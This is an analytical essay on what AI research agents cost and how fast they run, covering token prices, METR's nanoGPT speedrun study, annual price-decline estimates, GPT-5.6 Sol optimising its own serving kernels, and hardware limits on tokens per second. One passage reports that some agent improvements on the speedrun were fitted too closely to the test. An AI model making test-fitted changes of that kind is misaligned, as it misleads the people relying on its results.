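OpenAI values the tokens at $600 but does not disclose what it pays to produce them, and the two amounts could differ greatly. If OpenAI spends 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue, as Epoch AI inferred for Anthropic in 2025, $600 of use costs it about $360. The ratio for OpenAI's newest model could be quite different.

The cost of serving a model can also fall while its list price stays the same. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), writes that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the company's serving software, which cut serving costs by 20%, and that other changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

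Even the public price depends on how soon the customer needs an answer. Anthropic charged half price for the 5.1 models when customers submitted work in batches and could wait for the results. It charges double for a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times faster. A laboratory may pay much less than the list price if it runs its agents overnight on spare chips, and may pay more if it wants the fastest answers.

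### What two research results cost

The price of a finished result avoids some of these difficulties, because it includes the cost of dead ends. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the price of two results. The first is an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Several agents running Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack, with occasional guidance from one researcher. They searched the literature, did calculations and discussed ideas with one another. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at API prices.

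This comes to almost $1,700 an hour, more than eleven times METR's rate for a person. But because many agents worked at once, it is better to compare the cost of the whole project than the cost of an hour. For $100,000, a laboratory could hire a researcher at $150 an hour for 667 hours, or about four months. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, which suggests that four months of one specialist's time would probably not have been enough. The researcher who guided the agents was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

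The second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, also cost about $100,000. The model wrote a billion tokens, so each million cost about $100 including input, compared with $132 in the worked example. The attack needs far too much data to run, so its correctness depends on a mathematical argument. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours writing the paper and learning enough cryptography to check the claim. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000 to the cost. The HAWK result was much easier to check, because the agents could run the attack and see that it worked.

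Anthropic chose to publish these two projects because they succeeded. Its searches on several other ciphers found only limited improvements, and a fair price for a discovery would include a share of their cost. Both results are in cryptography, where researchers can check whether an attack works by computer or by proof. The two AI research papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned from agents were much cheaper, but both failed, so they don't show what a success would cost.

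### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

All these prices are for particular tasks, and they could rise as agents take on longer ones. Ord made this argument in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). It starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years. If the cost of completing a task at the horizon grows at the same rate, the cost per human hour stays constant. If it grows faster, the best agents become less competitive with people on cost even as they become more capable.

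Ord took the costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its token budget. Each curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost for every point on the curve. The lowest hourly cost was 40 cents for Grok 4 and $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limits of what the models could do, Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour, and o3's rose to $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. GPT-5's cost rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs.

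Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use would lag further and further behind what METR's trend shows to be possible. Ord cautioned that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older OpenAI model, which may have made those two models look several times too expensive.

Critics have a more basic objection: the budget in METR's chart is a limit on spending, not the amount a typical task uses. Raising the limit lets a model finish a few very long tasks, which pull up its estimated horizon. Dividing the limit by the horizon then treats every task as if it cost as much as the longest ones. In METR's records of individual runs, GPT-5's median cost when it succeeded on tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, but Ord's method needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that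 range. In the same data, successful runs near each model's horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen as models improved.

The critics make the stronger case about what these models cost on METR's tasks. Counting only successes makes agents look cheaper than they are, since they may succeed mainly on the easier tasks of a given length. But if half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the share only doubles to 6%. Ord's observation that each model gets diminishing returns from extra spending does not depend on the disputed prices.

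Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, reaches a similar concern from the failure rate. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every T hours of task length. An attempt at a task of t hours costs c × t, and the agent needs 2^(t/T) attempts on average, while a person paid w an hour costs w × t. The agent is cheaper up to

t = T × log₂(w / c)

If an attempt costs 3% as much as a person, the limit is about five times T, or ten hours for a model with a T of two hours. Halving the price of tokens would add two hours to that limit, while doubling T would add ten. On this model, reliability matters far more than price, as Stakenborg concludes. The calculation is too pessimistic for work in which the agent can find and fix its mistakes, because it assumes that the agent must start over after every failure. It also leaves out the human interventions that rescued many of OpenAI's longer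 tasks.

METR has since measured cost against results on a real AI research problem, the nanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI judge suggested that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% reduction in training time. METR then gave each of six models up to five days and up to $10,000 for tokens and experiments. It calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person would achieve the same improvement. The model is better value than a person only below that budget.

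The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest final improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the test. The horizon also depends heavily on the estimate of human effort. For Opus 4.8, it falls to $120 if people need $1,000 for each 1% improvement and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

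A laboratory should stop paying the agent well before the horizon. The horizon is based on total results, but the next dollar should go to whichever of the agent or a person would do more with it. Because the agent makes its easiest improvements first, its total may still be ahead long after a person has become the better buy.

These results are compatible with the low costs on METR's software tasks. Agents cost little to run on work they can finish, but on an open-ended problem they run out of good ideas, and further spending achieves little. One of the human contributors told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so newer models may have much longer horizons. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas most researchers use them as assistants.

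Tokens were a small part of the cost in most of these runs. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the spending, partly because METR's software gave each agent continuous access to 32 GPUs. Free inference would have saved at most about 30%. METR thinks even a much cheaper setup would probably not have increased the largest speed-up the agents found.

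## Projecting how fast the price will fall

Two trends push the price of an hour of AI research work in opposite directions. The fixed-ability price, which is the cost of reaching a given level of performance with whichever model is cheapest at the time, has fallen several-fold a year on most benchmarks. The frontier price, which is the cost of running the most capable model available, has often risen, because developers get better results from larger models and from models that write more before they answer.

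*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how inference can get cheaper while the best available score gets more expensive. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

The two trends lead to very different numbers of copies that a laboratory can afford to run. Suppose a laboratory's best model costs $100 an hour and its budget is $100 million a year, enough for a million hours. If the fixed-ability price then falls fivefold in a year while the frontier price triples, the same budget will buy 5 million hours at the old level of ability, or about 333,000 hours of the new best model.

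Until a model can do a researcher's job, a laboratory that wants the most capable help has to pay the frontier price. The first model that can do the job will probably also be sold at the frontier price. After that, the price of the same ability should follow the fixed-ability trend, so how fast that trend falls determines how long AI researchers stay expensive.

### Measuring the two trends

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise the method in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Roodman used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score over time. That cost fell 47% a quarter on average, which compounds to about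 13-fold over a year.

Their most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at a cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model of that generation, matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or nearly 100-fold a year, which is much faster than is typical. The example also involves very short tasks. At Luna's current price, $0.0004 buys at most about 330 output tokens, while the research task priced earlier used more than 24 million tokens in total.

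The rate varied by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. It also slowed over time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reached a given score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology bring the price down. Costs do not always fall smoothly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

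Gundlach and colleagues, a team at MIT, got a lower figure of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, then fitted

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × years

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which gives more weight to a gain from 90% to 95% than to one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the cost of a constant score changes each year. With natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 means the cost falls 5.3-fold each year. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it.

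By this method, the price fell each year by a factor of 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, 11.7 on competition mathematics and 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. The software benchmark is the closest of the three to AI research, but it has the weakest evidence, with only 13 data points and a 90% confidence interval that runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a price rise.

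On the same three benchmarks, the cost of running the model with the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The main analysis includes only five to seven such models per benchmark, so the exact rates are unreliable. Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run fixed, GPQA scores improved only about half as fast.

Prices per token show a similar split between cheap models and the best ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier, while time explained only 3% of the variation in price among flagship models. The tiers depend partly on price, however, so a flagship that became much cheaper would move into a lower tier and its price cut would not count as a fall in flagship prices.

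### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of how fast the price of AI falls range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found annual declines of 9- to 900-fold, depending on the score a model had to reach. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, uses measured costs per task. Two economics papers instead adjust the list price per token for differences in model quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to heavily used models, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers hundreds of models from January 2025 to July 2026.

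| Source | What it tracks | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | about 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | List price per token at constant quality, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
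| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality, across the market | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token of models already on sale | 1.07-fold |

Much of the difference comes from which models each estimate includes. Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model at each score, while Zhu averages over the whole market, including poor-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues added poor-value models to their own analysis, their estimate of the annual price fall on GPQA shrank from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest model at a given level gets the faster rate, but a laboratory that runs its research on its own models may not, because the cheapest model may belong to a competitor.

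How fast the price falls also depends on the score. On GPQA, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. The first AI researcher will be at the top of the capability range when it appears, so its price may fall quickly at first.

Estimates of the price decline per token and per task can differ, because newer models may write more or fewer tokens to do the same job. Zhu found no reliable evidence that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task fell at all. But this is weak evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu had token counts from only one point in the summer of 2026 and applied them to earlier months. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

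A more serious problem is that some models may score well because they saw the test questions in training. Their scores then rise faster than their real ability, which makes ability look cheaper than it is. Zhu tested this by removing six benchmarks that showed signs of the problem. The ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998), but under two of the three statistical methods, about half of the apparent gain in ability disappeared, and the estimated price fall shrank considerably.

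Distillation has a similar effect. Developers train a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, and Epoch AI warns that the small model often does disproportionately well on benchmarks while being more brittle elsewhere. The price of a given benchmark score has therefore probably fallen faster than the price of research ability. OpenAI estimates that Luna outperforms Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at an almost 99% lower cost per task. A laboratory would still need to test whether Luna could replace Fable 5 on a week-long research project.

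### What brings the price down

Open models help separate falling costs from shrinking profit margins. Anyone with suitable chips can host them, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year among open models. They assume that hardware gets 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, a factor of 1.43, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open models roughly estimates the effect of competition. Multiplying the factors in the table gives the total.

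| Source of the annual fall | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The estimate for competition is especially uncertain, since the 90% interval for open models on the mathematics benchmark runs from 1.9- to 11.3-fold. Competition lowers the price customers pay without lowering what a laboratory spends to run its own models. The combined effect of hardware and algorithms, about 4.6-fold a year, is therefore probably a better guide to a laboratory's own costs than 13-fold.

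"Algorithms" here covers several kinds of improvement, including smaller models. Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability, and a design called mixture of experts uses only part of a model for each token. Du cites a DeepSeek model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which cuts the arithmetic per token 18-fold. This approach probably has a limit, because Epoch AI expects models below some size to be too small for strong general agentic ability, however well developers distil them.

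Costs also fall when models use fewer tokens for the same work. To reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-5.6 Sol as 54% more token-efficient on agentic coding, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI’s New GPT-5.6 Sol Wants to Fix AI’s Biggest Cost Problem* (2026). Depending on how OpenAI calculated this, the same work takes between 35% and 54% fewer tokens.

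Shorter answers alone would reduce a research agent's costs by less than this suggests. In the worked example priced on Claude Fable 5.2, output made up 30% of the token bill and most of the rest was for cache writes and reads, so halving the output would cut the bill by 15%. An agent that finishes in half as many steps saves much more, because it also re-reads its history half as often.

Competition can bring sudden price cuts. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. The price of o1 seems to have included a large margin, but R1 may also have been much cheaper to run, so Du goes too far in concluding that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost.

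Competition can also leave prices temporarily below a sustainable level. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives two examples of heavily used models whose developers launched them at promotional prices and raised the prices later: Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash in August 2026. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's post raised the broader concern that some of the fall in prices may reflect investors covering AI companies' losses. If so, part of the fall could reverse when investors want a return.

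### GPT-5.6 and its own running costs

OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 show both trends within one family of models. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. It left the price of Sol, the most capable, unchanged, but offered a faster mode at twice the price. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) estimates that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI's average.

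Sol had helped to make these models cheaper to run. According to an OpenAI engineering account, it analysed production traffic to find where some machines were overloaded while others were idle, and tested new ways of routing requests between them. It also rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on the chips, by looking for work that the chips could skip, do in advance or do in parallel. The kernel work helped produce the 20% cut in serving costs mentioned earlier.

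The other large gain came from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. When the guesses are right, the chips produce several tokens each time they read the main model's weights. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model, monitored the training and intervened when something went wrong. This work made token generation over 15% more efficient.

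A model that lowers its own running cost creates a feedback loop, because it frees chips for more copies, which can look for further savings. If the two gains are separate and multiply, the cost per token falls to 0.8 / 1.15 = 0.70 of what it was, a factor of 1.44, which is about as much as a year of hardware progress. But a 13-fold fall in a year would take about seven such rounds, and a 4.6-fold fall would take about four, so most of the historical decline must have come from other changes, including better models.

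People still set the goals, the permissions and the measures of success, and decided which code went into production, according to henry (2026) in *GPT-5.6自己优化自己实锤了，新的左脚踩右脚已经出现*. OpenAI's figures also don't show how much its engineers would have saved without Sol, so we can't measure the strength of the loop, which is how much the model increased the savings or how much sooner it made them happen.

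Kernel work suits current models unusually well because a computer can check the results with little computation. But if memory delivers about 30% of its rated bandwidth, as in the earlier benchmark runs, perfect software could make the same model on the same chips run at most about 3.3 times as fast on work limited by memory, unless it also reduced how much data the chips have to read. Further savings would then require a different model or new hardware.

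A faster kernel lets the same hardware run more copies of an AI but doesn't make any copy better at research, so models of an intelligence explosion include efficiency growth as an input separate from research ability.

### How long until an AI researcher is affordable

Suppose the first AI that can do a researcher's job costs $1,000 for each hour of human work it replaces. If the price falls by a factor of r each year, the time in years until it reaches a target price is

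t = ln(1,000 / target) / ln(r)

The price would have to fall 20-fold to reach a target of $50. The table also shows when the price would reach $150, the rate METR uses for a person's time.

| Annual fall | Basis | Time to $150 | Time to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 9 months | 14 months |
| 5-fold | Low end of Gundlach and colleagues | 14 months | 22 months |
| 3-fold | Roughly the part due to algorithms | 21 months | 33 months |
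| 1.67-fold | Zhu | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 1.43-fold | Hardware alone | 5.3 years | 8.4 years |

If the price falls 3- to 13-fold a year, an AI researcher that is at first far too expensive for general use becomes much cheaper than a person within about one to three years. That delay could matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, where forecasts may depend on what happens in a single year, but much less if takeoff takes a decade.

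The starting price affects the projection less than the rate of decline does. If the first AI researcher cost $2,000 an hour instead of $1,000, the price would reach $50 three months later with a 13-fold annual decline, five months later with a 5-fold decline and eight months later with a 3-fold decline.

Assuming a constant rate may overstate how long a customer would wait, because prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new. If the price falls 66% in the first quarter and the rate eases to 32% a quarter after two years, as in Epoch AI's data, the price drops from $1,000 to $50 in about ten months. However, part of that early fall is probably a shrinking premium, which the laboratory doesn't pay when it runs its own model. The laboratory's own cost would take just under two years to fall by the same amount if it fell 4.6-fold a year, the estimate based on open models.

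The timing would also depend on a few releases. Half of the total price fall in Zhu's data came in February and September 2025. The drops in those months came from new models, while the prices of existing models barely changed. A laboratory's inference price might therefore change little for many months and then fall severalfold when the laboratory finishes training a smaller model.

A laboratory wouldn't need to wait for the price to fall to $50 an hour before using the AI. Some research is worth much more than $1,000 an hour, including work on making the AI cheaper. A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on serving would save $2 billion a year by cutting that cost another 20%. At $1,000 an hour, a project that achieved this would be well worth the money even if it took 200,000 hours of AI research, which would cost $200 million. The first copies would probably work on problems like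 this, which could shorten the delay for everyone else.

By the time the first AI researcher becomes cheap, the laboratory will probably have a better one. If the price of the best model starts at $1,000 an hour and triples each year, it will reach about $7,700 after 22 months, when the original level of ability will have fallen to $50 an hour. The laboratory could then buy one hour of the best model or about 150 hours of the older level. The better choice would depend on whether the older model can do the work and how much it costs to check that work.

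Cheaper tokens would have less effect for today's agents, which still need supervision. Another commenter on the post by Roodman and Bye predicted that the cost of finished, trustworthy work would fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score, because finished work includes retries, checks and human approval. In the earlier example of a three-hour research task, a 13-fold fall in token prices would cut the cost of replacing an hour of human work only from $57 to $41. The rest would fall only if the agent became more reliable or the checks became quicker.

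### What could slow the fall

All these projections assume that the price of computing will fall or hold steady each year. A chip shortage could make it rise. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

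If buyers bid up the rent of chips, software has to improve just to keep the cost per token from rising. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a task 3.2-fold each year. If the cost of computing stays the same, the price of the first AI researcher takes 2.6 years to fall from $1,000 to $50. If computing becomes 30% more expensive each year, the fall takes 3.3 years. If the cost of computing doubles each year, the price falls only 1.6-fold a year and takes 6.4 years to reach $50. Rents are unlikely to double for six years in a row, but one such year in the middle of a takeoff would limit how many copies could run when the number mattered most.

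The price decline may already be slowing. Zhu's quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a moderate fall. Scarce chips could explain this, but so could a gap between releases of cheap models, since the series ends in the same month that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%. Seven months is too short to distinguish a change in the trend from an ordinary pause between price drops.

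Higher rents would affect some laboratories later than others. A laboratory that had leased its chips for several years at a fixed price would keep paying the old rent, but each hour of internal research would cost it more in lost income from customers. A laboratory that needed to rent more chips to run a growing number of copies would pay the new price for them.

A memory shortage would especially raise the cost of running research agents, because each copy needs its own KV cache. Ten copies of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each with 128,000 tokens in context, need 172 GB in total for their caches and share 16 GB of weights. A distilled model with half as many weights but the same size of cache would reduce the total from 188 GB to 180 GB, or only 4%. Halving the size of each cache instead would reduce it by 46%. If memory prices rose, smaller models would therefore do little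 to offset the increase for agents with long histories, unless their caches shrank too.

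## Working out how fast one copy can work

Cheaper tokens let a laboratory run more copies, but they don't make any one copy faster. For a given model and type of chip, serial speed has a limit that more money can't raise. *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (Steinhardt, 2022) was an early attempt to calculate that limit. When a reader asked the reason for the calculation, Steinhardt replied that if future AI systems do research and development, it matters how quickly they do it.

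### Memory bandwidth and communication delay

To write a token, the chips have to read the weights that the model uses for it and the copy's KV cache. If the weights take up A bytes, the cache takes up K bytes and each of n chips can read W bytes per second, then

tokens per second ≤ n × W / (A + K)

Meta's Llama 3 70B makes a simple example because it is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its weights for every token. At two bytes each, its 70 billion weights take up 140 GB. An Nvidia H100 can read 3.3 TB per second, so a single chip would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights once. With a short context, it could write at most 24 tokens per second. (In practice the model needs at least two H100s, since each holds only 80 GB.)

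This formula has 100 chips writing 100 times as fast as one because it leaves out the time they spend exchanging results. Each chip holds a slice of every layer, and about four times per layer the chips must combine their partial answers before any of them can continue. These exchanges slow the chips down because each hop from one chip to another takes about a microsecond, however little data it carries. The amount of data is small, and Zhao and Liu note that it rarely exceeds what the fast links between neighbouring chips can carry.

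Erdil assumes that the chips form a grid, so that each exchange involves only one row or column of about √n chips. The time per token is then roughly

time per token = 8 × layers × 1 µs × (√n − 1) + A / (n × W)

The 8 comes from four exchanges per layer, each of which goes around the row twice. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which gives these results:

| H100 chips | Time reading weights | Communication delay | Tokens per second |
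|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 ms | 0.3 ms | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on about 26 chips, and adding more slows it down. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out several smaller delays. In 2024, the fastest commercial service running the model on Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens per second.

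When a model runs on the number of chips that makes it fastest, doubling the memory bandwidth speeds it up by only about 25%. Erdil finds that a dense model's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this rule. The 540-billion-parameter version was 68 times as large as the smallest one and took eight times as long per token. A dense model four times as large as today's would run about half as fast on the same chips.

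Newer GPUs increase the speed of a single copy, but slowly. Erdil's more detailed calculation puts the top speed of Llama 3 70B, with its weights compressed to one byte each, at 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 and 152 on the H100, two generations later. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, so new GPUs have done much more to increase the number of copies than to speed up each one.

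A long context slows a copy further. Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, has 244 GB of weights and needs 36 GB of cache for a context of 100,000 tokens. With that much context, one copy reads 15% more data for each token. If seven such copies share the chips, the chips read about as much cache as weights, and adding more copies no longer makes reading much more efficient.

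Developers can reduce this burden by compressing the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 KB per token of context, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2. They can also divide one copy's cache among several chips, which read their shares at the same time and then merge the results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes this as a way to generate tokens faster when the context is long, although support for it is still patchy.

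### Reading fewer weights and guessing ahead

A mixture-of-experts model partly avoids the size problem, because the chips read only the few blocks of weights, called experts, that are active for each token. According to Quilici and colleagues, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. At half a byte each, the active weights take up 24.5 GB. Eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at 8 TB per second each, could read them in 0.38 milliseconds, which would allow about 2,600 tokens per second.

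Real systems are much slower than that. With the 30% memory efficiency and 5-millisecond fixed delay from Epoch AI's benchmark runs, each token would take 6.3 milliseconds, so a copy would write about 160 tokens per second. The fixed delay makes up about 80% of the time per token, so doubling the memory bandwidth would make the copy only 11% faster.

Sharing the chips also reduces the benefit of having few active weights, because different users' tokens need different experts. If a model uses one expert in s for each token and the choices are random, b users together need a fraction

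1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of all the experts. With s = 32, one user needs 3% of them, 32 users need 64% and 100 users need 96%. A laboratory that wants the full speed of a mixture-of-experts model therefore has to give up most of the savings from batching.

Speculative decoding, which helped make GPT-5.6 cheaper to run, also makes each copy faster, because it gets several tokens from each read of the weights. A draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then replaces that one. The rule for accepting guesses gives the text the same statistical properties as text the main model writes alone, so the extra speed doesn't reduce quality.

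If the draft model guesses g tokens at a time and each has a probability a of acceptance, one round produces an average of

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

tokens. With five guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, that is 3.4 tokens. If the draft model takes a tenth as long per token as the main model, the round takes 1.5 times as long as writing one token normally, so the copy writes 2.2 times as fast. Guessing further ahead soon stops helping, because at an 80% acceptance rate the average can never exceed five tokens per round.

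Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. Epoch AI reports that the best current implementations triple decoding speed for a fixed number of users. The technique works best with few users, because checking several guesses at once requires extra arithmetic, and the chips have spare arithmetic capacity only while they wait for data from memory.

### Chips that hold the weights in on-chip memory

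GPUs keep a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory spread among its 900,000 cores. Cerebras (2026) gives the memory's total bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second, about 2,600 times that of a Blackwell chip. At that rate, reading the active weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take about a microsecond.

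A large model doesn't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras splits its layers across several and passes each token's intermediate results from one wafer to the next. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 20 wafers to handle a context of a million tokens. At 5 microseconds per transfer, the transfers alone would take about 100 microseconds per token, which would limit a copy to about 10,000 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time.

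OpenAI runs the fastest version of GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives this version's speed as up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times as fast as Standard mode, which implies about 54 tokens per second for Standard. Cerebras states that both modes use the same weights at the same precision.

Xie and colleagues put this hardware's speed on frontier models much higher, at about 2,000 tokens per second, and expect nearly 4,000 from its successor, the CS-4, which runs the same wafer at twice the clock speed. Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times as fast as GPUs, but according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, the comparison uses only gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller model than Sol.

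GPUs have also become faster than many people expected. In August, Xie and colleagues thought that Blackwell chips would reach at most 200 tokens per second per user, and about 100 in normal use. Six weeks later, OpenAI released an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs on Blackwell. Harris (2026) reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that it writes up to eight times as fast as Standard mode. If Astra's Standard mode is about as fast as Sol's, Ultrafast's top speed is roughly 430 tokens per second.

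The table below lists speeds for several models. The figures for Claude come from measurements in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), and the figure for the open model GLM 5.3 comes from a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Llama 4 Maverick in May 2025, and Cerebras announced the result at the time.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second for each user |
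|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | Not stated | About 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | GPUs | About 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast | Not stated | Over 100 at first, later about 70 |
| GLM 5.3 | AMD MI355X | 208 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | Up to 750 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Nvidia Blackwell | 1,038 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Cerebras | 2,522 |

Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, was well behind the best models in 2025. A laboratory can get thousands of tokens per second today if it uses a weaker model, but the most capable models run more slowly.

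Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, also makes chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory. Erdil puts their bandwidth at up to 80 TB per second, 24 times that of an H100. In 2024, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips, which again shows that more memory bandwidth helps little once other delays dominate.

On-chip memory takes up a lot of space, so these chips hold little data. A Cerebras wafer has less than a sixth of the 288 GB on a current high-end GPU, and the copies' caches have to share the wafer's memory with the weights. In May, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context, but almost half of the agent requests that Xie, Nanos and Kan collected were longer than that. Xie, Shan and Chu expected OpenAI to limit Sol to about 256,000 tokens on Cerebras hardware to save memory, although Cerebras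 says the context settings match the standard version's. If a limit applies, a research agent with a long history would have to summarise its work more often to run at full speed.

### What extra speed costs

Putting fewer users on the same chips makes each copy faster but raises the cost per token, as in the earlier example of a shared rack. SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off on real systems in its InferenceX benchmark, which includes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents. The following results are for GLM 5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model, running on AMD's MI355X chip.

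| Tokens per second for each user | Agents at once | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | About 11 | 17,397 | $0.024 |
| 145 | About 5 | 8,075 | $0.052 |
| 208 | About 3 | 4,423 | $0.094 |

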